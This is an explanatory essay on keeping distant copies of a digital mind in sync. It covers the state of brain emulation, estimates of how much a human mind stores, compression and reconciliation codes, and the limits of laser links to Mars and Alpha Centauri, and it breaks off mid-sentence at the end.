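# Keeping distant copies of a mind in sync: physical limits, reasons for and against, and whether the copies remain one agent

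## What does it mean to keep copies of a mind in sync?

A mind that ran as software could, like other software, run in several places at once. Its copies would start out alike, but as they had different experiences, each would remember things the others did not, and perhaps come to care about different things. Keeping copies in sync means passing information between them so that they stay alike, or at least alike in the ways that matter to them. Some of the questions this raises are about physics and engineering, such as how much information has to travel and how long it takes to arrive. The rest are mostly philosophical, such as whether copies that differ are still one agent.

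No such mind exists yet. The best-developed proposal for making one is whole brain emulation, informally "uploading". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the brain did. They distinguish this from simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results but not the internal causal process behind them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. Two simulations of the same diarist might therefore agree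 on everything in the diary but invent different childhood memories.

A human emulation is a long way off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Work on the fruit fly is much further along, with complete wiring diagrams of its brain. In 2026 a startup called Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a whole fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. There is good reason to doubt the word "emulation", because a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell.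 Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at a later wave of online fly-brain demonstrations and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Eon's model also has no plasticity, according to Cuartopoder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. Two copies of it could never drift apart in what they remember, so they are no use for testing how to keep copies of a mind in sync.

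Guesses about when a human emulation might arrive range from "likely a few decades away", in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, to never. Emulation is feasible only if there is a level of detail, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, below which the finer workings don't affect what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A digital mind would not have to start as a brain scan, though. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* uses "digital people" for a wider class that could include minds unlike any present-day human.

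### Five copies

Suppose a digital mind of roughly human abilities exists and its operators can copy it. Two copies, one of them the original, run in the same building on Earth. A third runs on the Moon, a fourth on Mars, and a fifth on a station near Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. All five think at about human speed.

Each copy started from the same saved *state*. A mind's state is all the stored information that determines how it will respond to its next input: its memories, skills, values and current thoughts. The saved state took at least 4.4 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so the copy there started later and was already behind the others on its first day.

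| Where the copy runs | Distance from the original | Shortest one-way delay | Shortest wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | about 30 metres | 0.1 millionths of a second | 0.2 millionths of a second |
| Moon | about 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Near Alpha Centauri | about 41 trillion km | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |

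The delays are distance divided by the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and real equipment would add to them. Mars has a range of delays because its distance from Earth changes as the two planets orbit the Sun at different rates.

### What can come to differ

The copy on Mars works with a technician called Wim, and over some months they become friends. One evening, when Mars is twelve light-minutes from Earth, Wim tells the copy that he is ill, and at his request it promises to tell nobody.

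At that moment the Mars copy differs from the others in its *current thoughts*. It is working out what to say to Wim, while the Earth copies are thinking about something else. Thoughts like these change within seconds, and most will be over before a signal describing them could reach Earth.

By the next morning, the copies also differ in their *memories in use*. Every day, the Mars copy now consults facts that no other copy has, including Wim's name, his illness, the promise, and which colleagues might ask awkward questions.

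The evening also left memories of what Wim ate, the noise of a pump in the next room, and a long story about an uncle. The Mars copy stores all of it but may never recall it. This is *unused memory*, information that a copy keeps but seldom or never consults. Much of a mind's unused memory dates from before the copying, so it is identical in all five copies and stays that way unless something overwrites it. Only the unused memory formed since the copying differs, and it keeps growing.

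*Values* are what a mind ultimately aims at or cares about, as distinct from what it believes, and they are harder to infer from the incident. The Mars copy may have applied the values it always had to a new situation, in which case an Earth copy in its place would have made the same promise. But months of friendship may also have changed its values, so that it now cares about Wim for his own sake, or puts loyalty above candour where it used to do the reverse. Gradual, unplanned change of this sort is called *drift*. The copy keeps quiet in both cases, so they look the same from outside until the Earth copies learn the facts. The copies will then agree about what to do if only the facts were missing, but they may disagree if the values have drifted.

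This division sorts a mind's contents by what they do, but the four kinds may not be stored separately. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Mind uploading and continuity*, a neural network forms a memory by changing the strengths of connections all over the network, and each change is relative to the state the network was already in. If so, the Mars copy has no file labelled "Wim" to send, and the same changes might mean something else in a copy that has since had other experiences. A digital mind with a different design might keep some of its memories as separate records, which would make the problem milder.

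### Exactly alike, or alike enough

Copies of a mind can be synchronised exactly, so that their states match bit for bit, or approximately, so that they are alike in what they know, value or would do, though the stored details may differ. Claude Shannon allowed for both in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), where he described the fundamental problem of communication as reproducing at one point, "either exactly or approximately", a message selected at another.

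In Wim's case, exact synchronisation would require the Earth copies to take on everything, including the noise of the pump. Approximate synchronisation might require only that they know about the illness and the promise and give them the same weight.

Exact synchronisation requires no messages in one situation, when identical copies of a deterministic program receive the same inputs in the same order. But the Mars copy's inputs come from Mars, so this is little help unless the copies live in identical sealed worlds, and it's not clear what purpose five such copies would serve.

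Approximate synchronisation needs a standard of closeness, and one candidate comes from the work on emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulations may behave differently from the original, and from one another, as long as each stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. They allow this because even a three-neuron system can be chaotic, so that tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other in detail. They also suggest a "softer" definition of emulation, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

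That is a sensible test of whether a copy is faithful to the brain it came from, but it doesn't measure synchronisation. The Mars copy may have behaved exactly as the original would have on Mars, including the friendship and the promise, yet it would still be badly out of sync with the copies on Earth. Any standard for synchronisation has to compare the copies as they are now, and someone has to decide which differences count.

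### Bits, bandwidth and latency

Information is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives a message can tell apart. Shannon gives the example of a teletype machine with 32 symbols that can be sent in any sequence. Since 32 is 2⁵, each symbol represents five bits, and a machine that sends *n* symbols a second has a capacity of 5*n* bits per second.

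A message takes fewer bits if the receiver could have guessed its content. As Shannon observes, telegraphers used this long before there was a theory of it, by giving E, the most common English letter, the shortest signal, a single dot. *Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to tell a receiver what it cannot already predict. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. If an Earth copy has no idea whether the Mars copy took its usual walk, a yes or no carries one bit. If it is rightly 99% sure that the Mars copy did, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, and a good code could average close to that over many days.

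The copies began as the same mind, so they can predict a great deal about each other. An *update*, the information a copy needs to match a change made in another, may therefore be far smaller than the copy's full state.

How well updates get through depends on two properties of the link. *Bandwidth* is how many bits the link carries per second. *Latency* is how long a signal takes to arrive, which can never be less than the delay in the table. The two can vary independently. A cargo ship full of storage drives, sent to Mars, would deliver an enormous number of bits per second of travel, but all of them would arrive months late. A weak radio transmitter might send few bits per second, but the first would arrive in minutes. Engineers can keep raising bandwidth for a long time, but they can't bring the delay to Mars below three minutes.

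Each copy experiences *staleness*, the age of its latest information about another copy. Latency sets the minimum staleness. On the evening of the promise, the Earth copies' information about Mars was at least twelve minutes old, however good the link, and their information about the Centauri copy is always at least 4.4 years old. Too little bandwidth adds to the staleness, because if a copy produces news faster than the link can carry it, a backlog builds up and the staleness keeps growing.

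### Three questions that people run together

People were already discussing this on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes them as an online group of techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians whose members included Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) set out the economics of copyable minds and argued that fast, cheap replication could again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values.

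Max M (1998), a Danish list member, raised synchronisation itself on 2 January 1998 in the post *Syncing up via the Human Core Definition*. He imagined his backups and clones racing through the galaxy at different speeds and wondered how they would share their memories when they met. He proposed storing what the copies had in common at the time of cloning. They could then exchange their differences from that shared core and build up a distributed collective memory. Another early list participant, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, describes long-standing misgivings about minds spread over large collections of computers: such a mind cannot "be of one mind" if light delay keeps much of it unaware of the current situation. Max M's scheme does not solve this problem, because organising updates more efficiently does not reduce light delay.

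In his 1998 post, Max M moves between three questions: whether the copies can stay alike, whether they would want to, and whether they are still one agent if they don't. He writes mostly about how to keep them alike. He assumes his own copies would want to pool everything, although he finds the idea of doing the same with other people "sort of an icky thought". He touches on whether the copies are all him only in asides, as when he hesitates between "I" and "we".

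Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The two copies in the same building could match bit for bit and still be two people, if being one person requires more than similarity. The Mars copy could have thousands of memories that the Earth copies lack and still, on some theories of personal identity, be the same person as them. Even with those differences, it could work with them as a single agent, meaning one system that uses its beliefs to pursue its aims. And copies with an excellent link might decide that most of what they could send isn't worth sending.

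Wim's secret raises all three. The memory of that evening could reach Earth in twelve minutes, given enough bandwidth. The Mars copy might not want to send it, and the Earth copies might not want a stranger's illness on their minds. Sending it might also break the promise. Cold Takes answers the question "Would a digital copy of me be me?" with "Sort of", and adds that the answer doesn't much matter for working out how digital people would change the world. It does matter for the promise, because the Mars copy will have told someone if the Earth copies are other people, but nobody if all five are one person, in which case the Earth copies must keep the secret too.

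## How much information must an update carry?

The Mars copy could update an Earth copy by sending its entire state to replace the old one. Cleverer methods should take fewer bits, so the size of the state is an upper limit on the size of an update. Estimates of that size for a human mind range from about a billion bits to tens of quadrillions, and they differ mostly because people count different things.

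### The size of the state

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, got the low figure from memory tests, not from measurements of the brain. In the experiments he used, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how the test scores were converted to bits. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory would help. Often a second group who had never seen the material took the same test, to show how much a sensible person could guess. Landauer counted the difference between the two groups' scores as memory and divided it by the time spent studying.

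Landauer's estimates of how quickly people store information in memory cluster around two bits per second. According to a table reproduced in the online essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, concentrated reading gave 1.2 bits per second and pictures gave 2.3. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes his method for pictures. He assumed that the brain assigns each picture a random string of bits. If the strings are short, a new picture's string will often match an old one by chance, and the viewer will wrongly "recognise" the picture, so the error rate can be used to estimate how long the strings must be. At two bits per second, with some forgetting, a person would gain a net total of about 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes, over 70 years.

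Merkle thinks the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Lawrence Hunter published a critique of the estimate in 1988. The title of Landauer's reply calls his figure "an estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities".

Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. A synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another, can be strong or weak, and the number of strengths it can reliably hold determines how many bits it can store. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Occasionally, one nerve fibre there makes two synapses on the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals,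 so any difference in size between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets its synapses. Across about twenty such pairs from three rats, the typical spread within a pair was 8% of the average size, while synapses in general ranged over a factor of 60. That range has room for 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store about 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26).

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) applied a different method to the same tissue and found 24 sizes, or between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. Twenty pairs of rat synapses are weak evidence about the human brain, but an error of a factor of two or three would hardly matter here. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies five bits by roughly 10¹⁴ human synapses to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which it rounds to 50 terabytes. That is around half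 a million times Landauer's figure.

The synapse figure is so much larger than what people remember partly because it assumes an observer who can inspect every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its own neurons. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what such an observer could read from what a network can "store *and* safely retrieve". The multiplication also assumes that each synapse can take any strength regardless of the others. Zheng and Meister point out that most of those combinations would not produce a working brain. Many synapses also presumably serve functions such as vision and balance, which Landauer's tests did not measure.

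Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information ever gets into a brain. The genome contributes at most 0.8 gigabytes. Someone who memorised at a memory champion's pace for a hundred years without sleeping would add less than 4 gigabytes more. The brain's remaining capacity may be redundant, or it may do something useful. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have much more hardware than storage requires.

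Both figures can be right, because they apply to different kinds of synchronisation. Keeping copies identical bit for bit means matching all 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, including any that make no difference to what the copies think or do, but if the copies only want to know the same things, they may need to match just a few billion.

An emulation's state could be even larger than the synapse figure suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8,000 terabytes for a network of individual neurons, a figure *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* also reproduces. The estimate assumes ten times as many connections and allows eight bytes for each, partly to record which neurons it joins. In Nowinski's *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024), the storage needed for a map of human synapses likewise depends on whether each entry includes the synapse's location and size. But copies of one mind start with the same map,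 so an update can leave out wiring that has not changed.

### A day's worth of change

If the Earth copy was up to date last night, it needs only what has changed since. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how fast people take in and act on information, and got about 10 bits per second for a wide range of tasks. Their example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The senses deliver much more information than this. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and with six million cones, an eye can take in more than 10⁹ bits per second.

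*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the lower figure counts pressing a different key, because that changes the text, but not pressing the same key slightly harder. The figure also varies with the task, so "about ten" is best taken as an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, and they exclude activities like dancing and dreaming, for which nobody knows how to define a rate.

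Over a waking day of sixteen hours, these rates give very different totals.

| What the copy sends | Rate | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|
| What it will later remember (Landauer) | 2 bits per second | 115,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes |
| What it took in or did in its tasks (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits per second | 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes |
| Everything one eye registered (Zheng and Meister) | 10⁹ bits per second | 6 × 10¹³ bits, or 7 terabytes |

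None of these measures the change in the synapses themselves. If, purely for illustration, a day alters one synapse in a thousand, recording the new strengths would take about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. Identifying the changed synapses would take more than twice that, bringing the whole update to around 200 gigabytes. This is a few hundred times smaller than the state but millions of times larger than what Landauer's tests would detect.

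Some large physical changes have very short descriptions. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes reorganised part of the wiring in their visual cortex. Before the experiment, a kitten could expect edges at any angle within a 180-degree range. Afterwards it could expect only a range of about 40 degrees, and describing that narrowing takes log₂(180/40), or roughly two bits. Someone who knew exactly how a kitten's brain develops could, in principle, work out the effect on the wiring from those two bits. Nobody can do this for a real kitten, but the designers of a digital mind might know its learning rules exactly.

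### What the receiver already has

Information theory has an exact measure of the smallest possible update. Let *X* be the state of the sender and *Y* the state of the receiver. The *conditional entropy* of *X* given *Y* is

H(*X*|*Y*) = H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*),

that is, the information in the two states taken together, minus the information the receiver already holds. It is zero if the receiver can work out *X* from *Y*, and as large as H(*X*) if *Y* is no help at all. Genomes show how much difference this can make. According to *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, a human genome takes one to three gigabytes to store, but perhaps 125 megabytes for a receiver who already has a relative's, and better encoding might bring that down to a few megabytes.

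David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved in 1973 that the Mars copy can send only the differences between the two copies without knowing what they are or seeing the Earth copy's present state.

Suppose each copy has a seven-bit string, and both know that the strings differ in at most one position. There are eight possibilities (no difference, or a difference in any of the seven positions), and if they are equally likely, the conditional entropy of one string given the other is three bits.

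| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Earth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Mars copy's string has ones in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. It writes these numbers in binary, as 001, 011, 100 and 111. For each column, it then writes 1 if the column has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. It sends the result, 001. The Earth copy does the same with its own string, which also has a one in position 6, and gets 111. The two results differ in the first and second digits. Writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match gives 110, which is binary for 6. The Earth copy flips its sixth bit and now has the same string as the Mars copy, which sent three bits instead of seven without knowing where the strings differed.

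The seven-bit string belongs to a scheme called a Hamming code, which *Code-based Cryptography* (2023) presents as a way of correcting transmission errors. The three-bit message, called a *syndrome*, identifies one of eight bins, each containing sixteen of the 128 possible strings. Any two strings in the same bin differ in at least three positions, so only one string in the Mars bin can differ from the Earth string in at most one position. *An algebraic approach to source coding with side information using list decoding* (2011) describes the same idea for longer strings, with the receiver picking the string nearest its own from the bin the sender names.

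Slepian and Wolf's theorem covers long messages. According to *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016), a sender that has never seen the receiver's version can send *n* letters using very little more than *n* × H(*X*|*Y*) bits, and the receiver will recover the message with high probability.

Minds don't fit the theorem's conditions very neatly. As set out in *"Real" Slepian-Wolf Codes* (2008), the original theorem assumes that successive letters are statistically independent and that everyone knows in advance how the two versions tend to differ. Later work loosens these assumptions. *Universal Slepian-Wolf coding for individual sequences* (2024) builds on a result of Jacob Ziv's in which both versions are fixed sequences, with no probabilities attached, and the sender still doesn't need to see the receiver's version.

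This method can add errors if the copies underestimate how far they have diverged. Suppose the Earth string also differs in position 2. The Earth copy then gets 101, compares it with 001, and concludes that position 4 is wrong. It flips a correct bit and ends up with three errors instead of two, and the procedure doesn't detect the mistake. In a mind, that could mean a false memory. The copies could allow for more differences by sending more bits, but they also need a way to check the result.

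### When close is enough

Approximate synchronisation can make the update smaller still. *Rate-distortion theory*, which also goes back to Shannon, gives the fewest bits the receiver needs to reconstruct the sender's message to within a chosen distance, called the distortion. The user has to specify how to measure it. *Distributed Source Coding Using Continuous-Valued Syndromes* (2007) describes the problem for a receiver that already has a related version of the message.

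If a state consists of a million random bits and the receiver's version is wrong in a random 10% of them, correcting all the errors takes 469,000 bits, even if the sender knows exactly where they are. If 5% of the bits may remain wrong, the minimum falls to 183,000, so removing half the errors takes about 39% as many bits as removing all of them. The general formula for this case is *h*(*p*) − *h*(*D*) bits per position, where *p* is the fraction wrong at the start, *D* is the fraction that may remain wrong, and *h*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). A sender that doesn't know the receiver's version may have to send somewhat more.

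Counting wrong bits is a poor way to measure the distance between minds, because it gives a bit about Wim's illness the same weight as a bit about the noise of the pump. A better measure would compare what the copies know, value or would do, but nobody has one, and rate-distortion theory doesn't supply it. For synapses, though, Bartol and colleagues' measurements suggest one tolerance that should be safe. If two synapses with the same history normally differ in size by about 8%, matching a synapse across copies more closely than that would mostly copy noise.

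### Checking for differences

After exchanging updates, two copies can be certain that they match exactly only if they send each other about as many bits as their state contains. With any shorter procedure, there would be two different states, *A* and *B*, such that two copies in state *A* would exchange the same messages as two copies in state *B*. A copy in state *A* and a copy in state *B* would then also exchange those messages, and would wrongly conclude that they matched.

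Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who began the study of such problems in 1979, showed that if a tiny chance of error is acceptable, a randomised check of two *n*-bit states needs only about log *n* bits. One method treats each state as a number. The Mars copy picks a prime at random, divides its number by it, and sends the prime and the remainder. The Earth copy divides its own number by the same prime and compares the remainders. In the first example above, the Mars string is the binary for 89 and the Earth string is the binary for 91. Divided by 7, they leave remainders of 5 and 0, so they can't be the same number. The check would fail only if the prime were 2, the only prime that divides the difference between them.

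With larger numbers, more primes could miss a difference, but they make up a much smaller share of the total. For a state of *n* = 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, if the copies choose among all the primes up to *n*², the prime and the remainder together take about 200 bits, and the chance of missing a difference is around one in seven trillion.

If the check fails, the copies can find the difference with a *hash tree*, which Merkle invented. Each copy divides its state into blocks and computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each one. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single top hash remains. If the top hashes differ, the copies compare the two hashes below, follow whichever one differs, and continue down to the changed block. Finding one changed block among a billion takes about 30 steps and a couple of kilobytes of data. But each step depends on the one before, so the search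 would take around six hours with a copy on Mars, twelve light-minutes away, and more than 130 years with one at Alpha Centauri. Sending many levels of the tree at once would reduce the delay.

Hash trees also help only when changes are concentrated in a few places. In the example where one synapse in a thousand changes, a billion blocks would hold about 100,000 synapses each. Practically every block would contain a change, so the tree wouldn't narrow down where the changes are. If memories alter connections all over a network, a method like Slepian and Wolf's would work much better.

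A mind that kept its memories as separate records could use *set reconciliation*, which finds the records that one copy has and another lacks. Suppose the Mars copy has records 3, 8, 14 and 21, and the Earth copy has only 3 and 21. The Earth copy sends the sum of its numbers, 24, and the sum of their squares, 450. The Mars copy's totals are 46 and 710, so the missing numbers must add up to 22 and their squares to 260, and only 8 and 14 fit. More missing records require more sums, but the message grows with the number of differences, and hardly at all with the number of records the copies share. The Mars copy can work out what the Earth copy is missing from a single message, so the method suits long distances.

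### Sending the experiences instead

The copies could also send each other their inputs instead of comparing their states. If the mind is a deterministic program, anyone with its state from the day of copying and a full record of what the Mars copy has since seen, heard and felt can rerun the program and get the Mars copy's current state, bit for bit. Replicated databases often work this way. Replay doesn't require anyone to know how the mind stores its memories, which is a great advantage if individual memories aren't stored as separate files that could be sent.

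It may not save many bits, though. A day's input from one eye was 7 terabytes in the table, compared with 200 gigabytes of synaptic changes in the illustration. Recording at the optic nerve would reduce the input at least tenfold, because the retina compresses the signal. A mind that lived in a virtual world, or dealt with others mainly by text, would have a far smaller record to send.

The record must also be complete, including the exact time each input arrived and any random numbers the program used. The hardware has to behave identically too, even in ordinary arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and parallel processors don't always add in the same order. If the mind is chaotic, a difference in the last decimal place can eventually make the replayed mind say something the Mars copy never said,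 and Wim's recorded answer would then no longer fit the conversation.

Replaying an experience also takes as much computing as living through it did. A machine running at human speed takes a day to replay a day, so it never catches up. One running ten times as fast takes about two and a half hours.

To reproduce the Mars copy exactly, the operators have to start the replay from the old saved state. This gives them another Mars copy running on Earth, but the original Earth copy still knows nothing about Wim. If they fed the Mars record to the Earth copy instead, the result would be a mind that had lived both lives, one after the other. It might react to Wim differently than the Mars copy did, because the Earth copy has had its own experiences since the copying.

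### When there are many copies

Suppose *N* copies each gather new information at *r* bits per second. To share everything, each must receive (*N* − 1)*r* bits per second from the others on top of its own *r*, so it takes in *N* times as much information as it would alone. Overlap reduces the load, because if all the copies read the same book, only one needs to send it. But people usually want several copies so that the copies can do different things, and then there may be little overlap.

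If each of five copies forms memories at Landauer's rate of two bits per second, it also receives eight bits per second from the other four. The total of ten is about the most Zheng and Meister think a person can take in. With a thousand copies, the others produce about 14 megabytes of memories each day. An ordinary internet connection could deliver that in seconds, but a mind taking in 10 bits per second would need 133 days to absorb it, during which the other copies would produce another 133 days of memories.

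Faster links can't fix this, since the bottleneck is inside the receiving mind. The operators could get around it by writing the memories directly into each copy's state, without the copy having to perceive or study anything. They would have to know how to fit changes from one mind into another that had since changed differently. They might also run out of space. A thousand copies would together form a human lifetime's worth of memories about every twelve days. Fifty terabytes might not be enough for that, even though it seems ample. If Landauer is right that flexible recall depends on having far more hardware than the memories alone would fill, a copy that remembers a thousand lives might need something like a thousand times the hardware.

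Otherwise, the copies have to be selective. Suppose each reserves half of its memory, or one bit per second of waking life, for news from the others. With five copies, each could send every other copy about 14,400 bits a day, or nearly 3,000 words of English at five bits a word. With a thousand copies, that falls to 58 bits, or eleven or twelve words, just enough to mention Wim's illness and the promise, but not the story about the uncle.

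## How much can be sent across a given distance?

An update has to fit through the link between the copies, however cleverly they have compressed it. Shannon worked out the most that a noisy link can carry:

C = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the link's capacity in bits per second, and *W* is the width of the signal's frequency band in hertz. *S* and *N* are the power of the signal and of the noise in that band, both measured at the receiver. If *W* is a million hertz and the signal is three times as strong as the noise, the capacity is two million bits per second, because log₂(1 + 3) = 2. Doubling that takes a signal fifteen times as strong as the noise, so each added unit of power raises capacity by less. A suitable code can make errors as rare as the users like, but only at rates below capacity.

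Widening the band also raises the capacity, but it lets in more noise. Noise from heat has a power of *kT* per hertz, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. With *N* = *kTW*, the capacity approaches *S*/(*kT* ln 2) as the band gets wider, but never exceeds it. Each bit therefore needs at least *kT* ln 2 joules of received energy. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, evaluates this expression at 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, and gets 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules. At that minimum, receiving a state of 10¹⁵ bits, a round number about twice the synapse estimate, would take 29 billionths of a joule.

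Sending a bit over a long distance takes more energy because most of the transmitted energy misses the receiver. A beam of wavelength λ from a transmitter of width *D* spreads at an angle of about λ/*D*. At twice the distance, it covers four times the area, so a receiver of fixed size catches a quarter as much of it. In the lecture slides *Write or Radiate?*, Rose divides the minimum energy per bit by the fraction of the beam that the receiver captures, so the transmitted energy per bit rises with the square of the distance.

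### Links so far

The longest-range test of a fast laser link is NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications experiment (DSOC), whose terminal launched on the Psyche spacecraft in October 2023. The five-metre Hale Telescope in California collected its signal, according to SciTechDaily's *NASA's Laser Sends Data 290 Million Miles to Psyche* (2024). NASA's timeline of the experiment lists top rates of 267 million bits per second from 31 million km (closer than Mars ever comes), 25 million from 225 million km, and 8.3 million from 400 million km (about as far away as Mars gets). Between the two longer distances, the rate fell almost exactly as the inverse-square law predicts. At 31 million km, the law would have allowed more than 1,300 million bits per second, but the equipment could send at most 267 million.

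DSOC later reached 494 million km. *Deep Space Optical Communications (DSOC)*, a page by JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the experiment, reports that DSOC's ground stations received 13.6 trillion bits in all. That is about 1.4% of a 10¹⁵-bit state in two years of intermittent use. The ground laser gave the spacecraft a beacon to aim at, but sent it only low-rate data. This imbalance didn't matter to scientists, who mostly want data to come home, but copies that wanted to stay alike would need a good link in both directions.

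Shorter links carry data much faster. In 2026, the Artemis II crew's spacecraft sent up to 260 million bits per second from near the Moon, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artemis II tests laser communications, delivers high-speed video from cislunar space*. A Chinese satellite in Earth orbit reached 120 billion bits per second. Cumhuriyet's *Çin, lazerle uzaydan Dünya'ya en yüksek veri iletimini yapmayı başardı* called this the highest rate yet, but Rojas (2026), in *A 200 gigabit laser link beamed from a tissue box sized satellite*, reports that a small NASA payload had already sent data faster. The Chinese satellite sent 12.7 trillion bits in 108 seconds, nearly as many as DSOC sent in total. Jiang (2026), in *China posts highest data rate in ground-based laser communication test*, reported that a Chinese team reached a trillion bits per second between two ground stations.

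| Link | Top rate, bits per second | Time to send 10¹⁵ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Between ground stations | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| From Earth orbit (NASA payload) | 200 billion | 83 minutes |
| From near the Moon (Artemis II) | 260 million | 45 days |
| From 225 million km (DSOC) | 25 million | 463 days |
| From 400 million km (DSOC) | 8.3 million | 3.8 years |

The times assume that each link runs day and night at its top rate, which none of them did.

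### A Mars link at 25 million bits per second

Suppose the Mars copy has a link that always runs at 25 million bits per second. It could send its whole state in 463 days, but by then it would have had another 463 days of experience.

A summary of what the mind took in and did, sent at the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister measured, would use one part in 2.5 million of the link's capacity. At full capacity, the link could send a summary of seventy years of waking life in about ten minutes.

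The copy could never finish sending a full sensory log, because one eye takes in about 10⁹ bits per second, forty times what the link can carry. After a year of continuous recording, Earth would have received only the first nine days. Sending the rest would take another 39 years, and the copy would record more during that time.

The day's changes to the synapses, around 200 gigabytes in the earlier illustration, would take about 18 hours to send, so the link could just keep up. At 8.3 million bits per second, they would take more than two days. A real link might therefore fall behind while Mars was on the far side of the Sun and catch up as it came closer, so whether it kept up overall would depend on its average rate over a whole cycle. The narrow margin doesn't mean much, because the 200 gigabytes was only an illustration.

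In general, if updates arise at an average of *r* bits per second after compression and the link carries an average of *C*, the copies can keep up only if *r* is less than *C*. Otherwise, after *t* seconds the backlog is (*r* − *C*)*t* bits, and the newest item has to wait (*r*/*C* − 1)*t* seconds to be sent. For the sensory log, *r*/*C* is 40, so after one day the newest item has to wait 39 days. The copies could keep up by sending less detail, but then their states would not stay identical.

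The condition also depends on how fast the minds run. A mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a human would produce news a thousand times as fast. At 2.5 million times human speed, its summary alone would use the Mars link's full capacity.

### Between the stars

If DSOC's equipment were at Alpha Centauri, the inverse-square law would cut its rate to about one bit every 23 minutes, even ignoring the starlight that would drown out the signal. *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison, 2018) describes a link designed for about that distance. The probe is about the size of a computer chip wafer and flies past Proxima Centauri, 4.24 light years away, at a fifth of the speed of light. It has a laser averaging ten milliwatts and a transmitter ten centimetres wide. If each detected photon (the smallest unit of light)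 conveys one bit, a receiver on Earth 2.3 km across could collect one bit per second. At that rate, a compressed photograph of a million bits would take 11.6 days, and a 10¹⁵-bit state would take 32 million years. The probe can't stop, so its signal weakens as it flies on, and the most it could ever return is 546 million bits, less than Landauer estimated a person remembers from a lifetime.

Lubin and colleagues also explain how to get more from each photon. The laser flashes in only one of every 1,024 time slots, so the position of the flash conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, possibly with a single photon. This would shrink the receiver to 720 metres, but the slots have to be short, which requires a wider band of frequencies, as Shannon's formula implies. A probe with a hundred times the mass could send data 10,000 times as fast and would take only 3.2 times as long to get there.

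These rates are so low mainly because the probe is tiny. A station that housed a digital mind would presumably have a proper power supply and could build much larger optics. Suppose that it and the Earth copies each had a round mirror one kilometre wide, and that they used light with a wavelength of one micrometre. The fraction of the light that the receiver catches is

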